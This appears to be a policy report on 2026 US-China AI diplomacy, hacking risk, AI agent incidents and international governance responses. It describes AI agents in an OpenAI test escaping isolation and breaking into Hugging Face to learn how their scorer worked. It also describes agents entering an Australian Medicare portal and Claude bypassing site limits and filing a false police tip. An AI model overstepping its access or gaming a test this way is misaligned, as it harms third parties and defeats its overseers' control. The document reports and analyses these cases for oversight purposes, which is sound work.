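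In September 2026, the month the UN Security Council met on AI, a journalist asked China's Foreign Ministry whether talks with Washington were a sufficient framework for governing AI. The spokesperson replied that China wanted the UN to be the main channel and was also willing to keep talking to the United States (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). When the United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine countries that November, ministry spokesperson Mao Ning objected to "closed and exclusive" circles (translated from 曾, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*, 2026).

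China's position is principled, but it also suits Beijing's interests. A UN process gives Beijing many potential allies, moves slowly, and is unlikely to require access to Chinese laboratories.

### From Geneva to Beijing

President Biden and President Xi agreed in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Staff from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In Lima later that year, the two presidents affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society calls this the only concrete understanding on AI the two countries had reached. The Geneva channel and the State Department post that had helped to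 run it both ended with the change of administration in Washington.

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, five weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. On the day he arrived, Singer (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the earlier dialogues had failed but that a new one could turn out differently. After the leaders met, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on keeping powerful models away from "nonstate actors" (Brookings, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, 2026). Beijing confirmed on 19 May that the two governments would hold talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The White House had not yet formally announced the talks, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After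 Trump Visit*.

The two governments described the talks differently. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that Bessent thought there would be no discussions if China were ahead in AI, and that he wanted to write American practices and values into the result and "roll those out to the world". The Chinese spokesperson described two leading powers improving AI governance together. The two sides also left chip export controls, their main technology dispute, out of the summit. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) attributes this partly to Beijing's progress towards making its own chips.

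Preparations took all summer. In July, Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Bessent would lead the American delegation and that China was still deciding which ministry would send officials.

### The September agreement and the November exchange

On 20 September in New York, the teams of Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed a communication channel for AI, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026). The Americans proposed alerts for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. China's Commerce Ministry called the talks the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

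Adding AI to the trade talks put it before senior officials who already met regularly, whereas the Geneva channel had depended on a few posts that a new administration could abolish. But a tariff dispute could now interrupt talks on AI safety. Finance and trade officials would also need help from security agencies to judge whether a criminal, a spy or a runaway AI agent had carried out a break-in.

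Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthrough, but quoted analysts who valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

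The White House called the same forum a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. The difference could matter in a crisis if one side argued that it did not have to report an incident involving an ordinary coding agent because the agent was not super intelligence. Neither government defined what counts as an incident. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that the talks "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

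Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, interviewed people involved in the talks about what should come next. The resulting article, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, suggests that the two sides first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what to do if one side fails to report. The article also recommends giving more countries a voice. A person on the Chinese negotiating side told the account that there had been too little time in September for such details.

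In November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations, an American non-profit, that the two governments were building a direct channel so that either could warn the other promptly, according to Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026). He also wanted to discuss pre-release checks on advanced models and human authority over important decisions. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that China's public summary mentioned neither the checks nor human authority, and that nobody had explained who would staff the channel or what should follow an alert.

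Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules for AI, while Xi asked the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on minimum guardrails, but a single news aggregator is weak evidence for such a significant claim. The United States had tightened its limits on AI chip exports to China just before the meeting. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) quotes analysts who expected the new limits to test the improved relationship.

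On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still gave November as the date of the officials' next exchange. By early December, there was no public report that it had taken place.

### Why cyber operations are hard to negotiate

The Chinese and American governments accuse each other of hacking. In February 2024, American agencies reported that a Chinese state group known as Volt Typhoon had kept access to some infrastructure networks for at least five years, apparently so that it could disrupt them in a future conflict. Anthropic blamed another Chinese state group for the espionage campaign of 2025. China denies such charges, and in October 2025 its Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of breaking into the centre that keeps China's official time.

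Countries can count missiles from satellites, but an exploit is code that loses its value once the other side learns of it and patches the flaw. A government that showed inspectors its exploits would give up the weapons it was trying to limit. An AI agent that can test a bank's defences can also rob the bank, so inspectors who found one would learn little about its owner's plans.

The two countries tried once before, in September 2015, when Barack Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. The agreement did not cover ordinary espionage, but it set up a hotline for cybercrime cases. The security company FireEye later recorded a steep fall in break-ins by Chinese groups, but the fall had begun a year before the agreement, and some groups may have become harder to detect. By 2018 a senior NSA official was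 saying that China had broken its promise. The narrow agreement may have changed behaviour for a while, but neither side had a way to verify whether the other was complying.

### What a hotline could do

A warning channel requires much less, because neither country has to reveal its weapons or stop spying. The receiving government can compare a warning with the activity on its own networks. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche points to Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow. He worries that without shared criteria for an alert and an agreed response, one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

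AI agents make that mistake more likely. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service in June 2026, during an internal exercise. If the service had been Chinese, officials in Beijing would have seen an intrusion from an American company with government customers. A quick call could have told them the cause and which addresses to block, though they would still have had to decide whether to believe the explanation.

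Both governments also have an interest in stopping criminals who use AI against banks and hospitals. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, although he thought distrust could limit them. Semafor reported that the debate in Washington did not follow party lines. Some people wanted a channel but were wary of trusting China, and others feared a dialogue could backfire. For instance, a government could use the channel to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident.

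A hotline also works only if somebody answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. That is a good reason to agree in writing beforehand who must respond and how soon, as Yuyuan Tantian proposes. The two countries would lose little if the channel failed, so building it makes sense even without much trust between them.

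### How far Chinese models trail

In June, Ferren cited estimates that China's leading models were three to eight months behind the American ones. Epoch AI had estimated that the gap had averaged seven months since 2023. Both figures describe general ability, and direct comparisons of hacking ability are rarer. CAISI, which also defends American developers against foreign rules, tested DeepSeek's models in September 2025. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

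The British estimate of a 4.7-month doubling time gives a sense of what such a delay means for hacking. At that rate, the leader's advantage in the length of task it can complete is:

advantage = 2^(months behind ÷ 4.7)

If the best Chinese model is three months behind the best American one, the American model can complete tasks about 1.6 times as long. If it is eight months behind, the ratio is about 3.3. When the best American model could complete a ten-hour task, the best Chinese one could therefore complete a task of between three and six and a half hours. That is enough to do serious harm to a weakly defended network.

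With the same delay, a Chinese equivalent of Mythos Preview, which was announced on 7 April 2026, would appear between early July and early December 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, so an equivalent could take until July 2027. These dates assume that Chinese developers progress at a steady rate despite the limits on chips.

### What open weights mean for controls

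Many leading Chinese developers publish their model weights. Anthropic was able to close the accounts behind the 2025 espionage campaign because the attackers were using its servers. If they had run an open model on their own machines, no company would have seen the requests or been able to stop them. Users can also retrain an open model to remove its safeguards, and sometimes a jailbreak is enough to bypass them. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.

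Limits on access to American models give defenders only months before someone publishes a comparable open model. That model then also helps defenders who never had access to Mythos.

Open weights also make it harder to keep powerful models from nonstate actors, which was Bessent's original aim. American companies can vet their customers, but China would have to persuade its developers to withhold weights that attract users abroad and that its diplomats promoted in New Delhi. China has little reason to do this while the United States restricts the chips those developers need.

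A narrower request would be for both countries to test a model's hacking ability before anyone publishes its weights. In Caixin, Gilad Abiri names developers' duties before release as the next subject worth discussing, and Bessent had put pre-release checks on his list. Each country could run its own tests and share only the method, so neither would have to show the other an unreleased model.

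## When AI agents caused the incidents, July to November 2026

A test of hacking ability can cause harm if the agents taking it escape. In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's internal tests broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, without being told to. Over the next three months, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed more cases of their agents interfering with other people's systems, including government systems.

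### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent is given a program with a known flaw and must exploit the flaw to retrieve hidden text. OpenAI ran it in early July on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it never planned to release. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking so that it could measure the models' full ability. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

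Some of the tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. The agents kept trying to solve them, and found ways to exchange messages through a shared internal service and to reach the internet.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They divided up the work, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments. They used login details exposed online and previously unknown flaws to gain extensive control over several groups of Hugging Face's servers in a weekend. They accessed five customer datasets,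 but Hugging Face said the attack affected no other customer-facing models or data, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

OpenAI (2026) first said the agents had been looking for the test's solutions in Hugging Face's database. Wijk and colleagues later concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. Most already had the hidden text, but they expected the scorer to reject it unless they had obtained it in the intended way. The scorer did not check this, so the attack did not improve their results. The later explanation is better supported because the investigators had more than a thousand records of the agents' actions and reasoning. On either account, the agents were trying to pass a test. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and then returned to the goal of finding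 a solution.

### Who noticed, and when

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents in training exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents overload an internal service, repairs it and resumes testing |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which detects and stops them |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who was responsible |
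| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI leads staff to agents that are now attacking the company's own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the agents to the Hugging Face break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly admits its involvement |

OpenAI says the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the agents' message board or understand its significance. The company's staff had evidence of the problem more than six weeks before the break-in, but it did not reach the people who could have stopped the tests.

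Hugging Face caught the intruders with an AI system that sorts security alerts, and reported the break-in to law enforcement. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked them because the material contained real attack commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how they instead ran GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, on their own computers and went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The safeguards were meant to stop criminals but delayed the victim's response, which supports the advice to keep an open model ready.

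OpenAI limited the outside investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records the investigators examined dated from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover the training in May and June, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, or the company's response. The investigators therefore could not check the events most relevant to whether OpenAI should have foreseen the break-in. They relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as "often-unreliable", to read the records. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the text, though the investigators said it had removed nothing important without a note to the reader.

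METR, which employs two of the three investigators, has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what investigators would need access to: the models, complete records, the training data and interviews with staff. A company can currently refuse any of these.

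### Late notice in Canberra and Philadelphia

After the break-in, OpenAI reviewed its earlier tests and found that one of its agents had also entered an Australian government website on 18 June. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent reached public and non-public files on the statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the government nearly three months later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach "fundamentally unacceptable" and said the company had taken too long to reveal it, according to *'Expressed my disappointment'* (Associated Press, 2026).

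Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on the Guardian and other outlets, gives a fuller timeline. OpenAI found the activity in mid-August but did not report it until 10 September, 84 days after the break-in, when it emailed a public inbox. The agency responsible then took five days to tell Australia's cyber intelligence service, and another week to ask OpenAI for details. The blog is a weak source, but Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also describes delays in Canberra. OpenAI has said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

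Anthropic had disclosed security incidents of its own in July and September. On 9 October it published more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). During tests and internal work, Claude had submitted sensitive forms on real websites, run commands on a server through a basic software flaw, reached data that required payment or special access, and worked around limits on what it could fetch from the web. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency. It described the real-world impact as minimal and the cases as much less serious than those it reported earlier.

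In one case, Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model opened a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders and submitted a form suggesting it might have information about one of them. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

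Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later and two days before it published its findings. Landymore (2026) reports in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* that the police complained nobody had informed them for months. They also pointed out that these cases involve "real victims, grieving families". Rosenberg (2026) reports in *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* that police officials met Anthropic's representatives.

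Anthropic's description of the impact as minimal is fair for this case, but largely because a spam filter blocked the tip. If the tip had got through, detectives might have spent weeks following it before Anthropic told them it was false. The company's judgement of an incident's severity is therefore a poor guide to how quickly it should notify the people affected.

Anthropic said it was changing how it trains Claude so that the model stops when it meets a restriction. It also cut off live web access in its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). This protects outsiders, but evaluators may learn less about how an agent behaves once customers let it use real websites.

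### Laws written for human intruders

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, punishes a person who "intentionally" gets into a computer without permission. Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 applies only if the intruder knows the access is unauthorised. A court cannot convict an AI agent, and no evidence has emerged that anyone at OpenAI meant to enter Hugging Face's systems. Executive Order 14409 had told prosecutors to pursue people who use AI agents to break into computers, but OpenAI was trying to contain its agents.

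A company can still be liable for carelessness. Hugging Face could try to sue OpenAI for damages, although Hugging Face's chief executive publicly thanked OpenAI for its collaboration. Developers may also find it harder to claim they were surprised by incidents after July, since they now know what agents can do when isolation fails. Hacking laws do not cover the false tip in Philadelphia, because anyone may fill in a form on a public website and the harm came from what the model wrote.

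Reporting rules have a similar gap. They usually require the organisation that suffers a break-in to report it, but in the Australian case OpenAI knew about the intrusion weeks before the government did. California's law on frontier models requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but it counts a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. The EU's rules apply to models on the market, so they may not cover an internal research model like the one that led the attack on Hugging Face.

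The break-in also led officials to worry about loss of control as well as misuse. OpenAI staff were running the test on a model that was never going to be released, so neither customer vetting nor a pre-release review would have prevented the break-in. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that, with current systems, AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments.

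### California's lawsuit

State prosecutors acted first. Alabama issued a subpoena in August, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), and 15 states demanded more information from OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says OpenAI "released" the experimental model, although the company was testing it internally. The mistake matters because most existing rules cover the release of a model.

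California sued on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court. Attorney General Rob Bonta relied on two older areas of state law, neither of which requires proof that anyone intended the break-in. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law lets the state act against conduct, such as polluting a river, that interferes with rights the community shares.

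California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes these main allegations:

- The attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.
- OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and constant monitoring.
- It lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that it had made only 27 of these incidents public.
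- It obstructed the state's investigation by supplying little beyond published material and redacted messages.

Bonta wants court orders that would make OpenAI change its practices, return money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the alleged violations. He also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be:

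80 incidents × 2 defendants × $2,500 = $400,000

That would be a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently, for example by the number of customers misled. But the orders would probably matter more than the penalties, because they could give a judge control over how a leading developer tests its models. Congress has not given any federal agency that power.

OpenAI replied that California was singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He added that the company would keep working with Bonta's office on standards for the whole industry.

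Anthropic's disclosures support the claim that other developers have this problem, but they do not rebut the allegation that OpenAI misled people about its own precautions. Some of the best evidence for the state on foreseeability comes from OpenAI's technical report. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the report shows that the company missed, or failed to act on, several signs that its models were breaking out. The state also disputes the popular picture of a "rogue" AI, because that picture draws attention away from the people who designed and supervised the test.

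OpenAI called the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Alignment means getting a model to pursue the goals its developer intends. The company found that training had rewarded some agents for probing systems they were supposed to leave alone, so a stronger barrier would contain that behaviour without removing its cause. A court can order better barriers and monitoring fairly easily, but it would have much more trouble deciding whether a model has learned the right goals. No ruling in the case was public by early December.

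### Britain's measures of 12 October

Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, warned in October that a major attack like the Australian one was "likely, if not inevitable" in the UK (Woollacott, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, 2026). On 12 October he announced a package that combined new work with ideas the government was still considering. The table draws on the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

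| Measure | Status when announced |
|---|---|
| Wider use of frontier models to find flaws in government systems | Decided, after two pilots |
| Tests of the newest models by the AI Security Institute | Under way |
| Plans for responding to incidents caused by AI agents | Work under way, no plan published |
| Changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Under consideration |
| Reporting of near misses | Under consideration |
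| Support for AI verification, which checks developers' claims about their systems | Details promised in the coming months |

The pilots had helped identify and fix more than 1,000 "potential" vulnerabilities, though the Cabinet Office left the word "potential" out of its summary. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Narayan also said the government's central monitoring service had helped cut the time to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. If attackers had a working exploit on day five, that improvement would reduce the exposure time from 45 days to three. This gain is worth more than a long list of new findings, but it applies to government systems and not to the private companies that run much of Britain's critical infrastructure.

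The AI Security Institute resumed its tests after the Trump administration had, according to Muncaster, blocked testers outside the United States from the newest models. The models being tested now included Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Britain's knowledge of what these systems could do had therefore depended on a decision by the US government.

The NCSC and the AI Security Institute are working out who should respond to incidents caused by agents, and how. The government expects such an incident to develop faster and spread more widely than the emergencies it usually plans for. Officials might have to stop thousands of agents running on a foreign company's computers, and only the company may know where they are. Richard Wainwright of the security firm Okta wanted lawmakers to consider "kill switches". But a switch helps only if someone realises in time that it is needed, and OpenAI took days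 to discover that its agents were responsible.

#### What the bill would have to change

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was in the House of Lords in October. As introduced in 2025, it would require operators of essential services, data centres and certain technology suppliers to manage their security risks and to report serious incidents, with a first notice within 24 hours. A hospital would have to report an intrusion by an AI agent, but the developer running the agent would not have to unless it was also a regulated business.

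The government said it would "explore" strengthening the bill against AI risks, including loss of control. Muncaster reported the amendments as settled, but the official announcement left their details to further talks with members of Parliament, technical experts and operators. Carla Baker of Palo Alto Networks said the effectiveness of compulsory reporting would depend on which organisations it covers, which models count as "frontier", and what counts as an incident. She also argued that companies must monitor their agents while they run, because they cannot report intrusions they have not noticed. Her company sells security products, but both long delays that autumn support her point.

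A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Airlines report near misses so that others can correct a fault before it causes a crash. The messages and internet access that OpenAI's team saw in late May would have been a good example. Reporting them to the government at the time might have prompted questions before the early July tests and could have warned other developers to check their own systems.

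Such a scheme would depend on companies recognising what they had seen, which OpenAI did not do in May. Companies might also report less if prosecutors could use the reports against them, as California has done with OpenAI's admissions. The Paris Call of November includes a promise to share alerts about serious incidents, but it is voluntary.

### The PHP emergency

The release of the PHP patches, nine days after Narayan's speech, tested a much older system of coordination. Before the release, the maintainers had shared the patches with distributors and firewall companies, and national agencies had warned organisations to prepare.

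Despite the secrecy, the first attempted attack came before the release, so somebody outside the group had either learned about the flaw or found it independently. National agencies could do little about that.

Even so, the preparation probably helped to prevent the feared wave of website break-ins. Software developers had spent years working out whom to warn, in what order and how long to keep a flaw secret. AI companies had no such routine for telling an outside organisation that an agent had entered its systems. PHP's maintainers could give distributors a patch in confidence, whereas OpenAI's warning to Australia went to a public inbox. Governments could fix that part of the problem cheaply by publishing a monitored emergency contact and agreeing on how soon AI companies must use it.

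OpenAI was involved in both kinds of emergency, since it had also supported the audit that exposed the PHP flaw. In its July disclosure, the company urged defenders to apply for access to its restricted models to find weaknesses before attackers did. The PHP audit shows that this advice has merit, but following it would also bring OpenAI more customers and make defenders more dependent on a company that had just lost control of its own agents.

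## Security returns to the leaders' agenda, September to December 2026

On 10 September 2026, OpenAI told the Australian government that one of its agents had entered the Medicare statistics portal. Thirteen days later, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council on the risks of their technology. By then, the leaders of 20 countries had called for compulsory tests of frontier models. In November, France persuaded governments and companies to sign a joint declaration on AI security.

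### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

The leaders' appeal was the work of Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Støre had explained his reasons in mid-September in Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026). He argued that governments would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of their products. A week earlier, Evan Hubinger, a research team leader at Anthropic, had publicly warned about the speed of AI development.

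The full text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), is less than a page long. It appeared on 21 September and refers to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. The leaders made three requests:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing", and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
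- Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can get expertise and trustworthy test results.
- UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, help verify compliance, and call states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The strongest word in the text, "mandatory", appears in a request the leaders made to companies, which cannot impose a duty on one another. To create that duty, each government would have to pass a law, which the leaders did not promise to do. They also left the capability thresholds undefined, as ministers had in Seoul two years earlier.

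Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed the call at first, since Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries.

The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) questioned whether global rules could work without the United States and China, neither of which had signed. The strongest models come from those two countries, so the signatories were mostly asking for rules on other countries' developers. Britain was not on the first list. France was also missing, as Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* pointed out, although it was about to raise the same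 subject at the Security Council.

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute welcomed the leaders' interest but wanted practical solutions to follow (Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*).

### The Security Council meeting

France held the Council's rotating presidency in September and called a meeting of ministers for the 23rd. The Council had discussed AI before. Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes one earlier discussion, an open debate that South Korea organised for 24 September 2025. The new meeting was the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France argued that the subject belonged before the Council because AI gives more people access to harmful cyber, biological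 and chemical knowledge.

Recent events helped France's case. The UN's scientific panel had just given a detailed account of the Hugging Face break-in, and on the day of the meeting Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, spoke publicly about the Medicare breach. OpenAI had also confirmed that its agents were involved in a May incident at RubyGems, a service that distributes code written in the Ruby programming language (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*).

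#### What the speakers asked for

Four guests spoke, and Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises their requests.

- Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN panel, wanted a common definition of an AI incident, a shared way to report incidents, and agreements that promote AI designed to be safe from the start. He also called for licences for frontier AI, according to Stanciuc.
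- Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring what models can do, quick and accurate incident reports, and secure channels through which governments and infrastructure operators could share vulnerabilities.
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, ways to verify them, common tests for misuse and loss of control, and notification of incidents that matter for global security.
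- Clément Delangue of Hugging Face wanted companies to share complete records of what their agents do, and called for wider use of open-source AI.

All four wanted better incident reporting. Delangue's company, Hugging Face, had to investigate a break-in in July without knowing whose agents had attacked it, and his proposal would require the most from companies. But complete records of a break-in contain working attack commands, so publishing them immediately could help other attackers. Investigators could receive them confidentially first. Delangue's case for open-source AI also suits Hugging Face, which hosts open models.

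Amodei's example of a narrow agreement was a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. A treaty has banned these weapons since 1975, so most governments would give up little by agreeing. A similar ban on AI hacking would be much harder to reach because the large powers spy on each other's computers and want to continue.

Altman told the Council that companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can keep it safe and monitor it. OpenAI had failed to monitor its own agents two months earlier. His standard would mean more if someone outside the company judged the evidence, as Bengio's licences would require. Bengio also rejected the companies' claim that competition leaves them no choice. "The race is not a law of nature," he said, and argued that companies that say they would slow down if they could are able to.

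#### What the governments answered

The French foreign minister, who chaired the meeting, urged countries to write rules together within the UN and set up a global system of AI governance, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. Britain's foreign secretary said that governments had to ensure AI was safe and make companies more open, and that AI's full benefits would come only once regulation was in place.

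The US representative, Michael Kratsios, said that rapid progress was no reason to pause. He also rejected any move towards global governance, the position he took on the American talks with China. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for more international cooperation and for equal weight on development and security. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) describes China's position as a call for shared global governance. Russia's deputy representative agreed that humans must keep control of AI, but wanted each state to decide how. He also said that any dialogue should be between governments and proceed by consensus, which would leave little role for the companies that had just spoken.

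The Council can impose binding duties on every UN member, but any of its five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto a resolution. Kratsios's speech suggests that the United States would veto compulsory tests, and Russia's position suggests that it might too. The meeting was a briefing, where members make statements without negotiating a text, but it gave governments the chance to question the heads of three AI companies about specific break-ins.

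Interest in AI extended well beyond the Council. The Center on International Cooperation reports that 128 of 194 speakers mentioned AI in the General Assembly's annual debate that month, compared with five delegations four years earlier.

### The Paris Call of 9 November

President Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November, some at the Élysée Palace and others by video. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman, Amodei and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, took part. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which cites the Security Council meeting, the Call for Control, the Seoul commitments and the G7 meeting at Evian as groundwork.

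The Paris Call is a voluntary commitment with three parts, set out in full in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

#### Common evaluation

The signatories promised to build a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. They gave particular attention to misuse, "including in the cyber and CBRN [chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear] domains", and to loss of control. The Bletchley Declaration had named cyber risk in 2023, but the main texts of the next three summits did not.

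They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public collection, which "could" include stress-test results and methods for attacking models. This would let a Kenyan official compare two models without access to either. But the signatories decide which results are sensitive. In hacking tests, the details that would help a defender most may also help an attacker, so the signatories could end up publishing little about those tests.

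#### Accountability and shutdown mechanisms

In the second commitment, the signatories promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. How much this requires depends on the country. The EU has binding rules for frontier models, whereas the United States has no federal standard that a developer must meet before release.

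The paragraph on developers then weakens the promise of independent evaluation. Companies will support outside tests "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that now chooses its own testers and decides what they may see could keep doing both. Seven weeks earlier, the Call for Control had asked for mandatory testing.

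Developers promised, without the qualifier "where appropriate", to disclose what their models can do, their limitations and their known risks. They also committed, without that qualifier, to having mechanisms that can stop a model's operations, "including during training and internal use". This wording would cover an unreleased research model like the one that led the attack on Hugging Face.

The shutdown promise covers only operations within the developer's control, which excludes any open model that other people have downloaded. A company can also meet it by restricting or pausing operations instead of shutting them down fully, and the text does not specify when it must take any of these steps.

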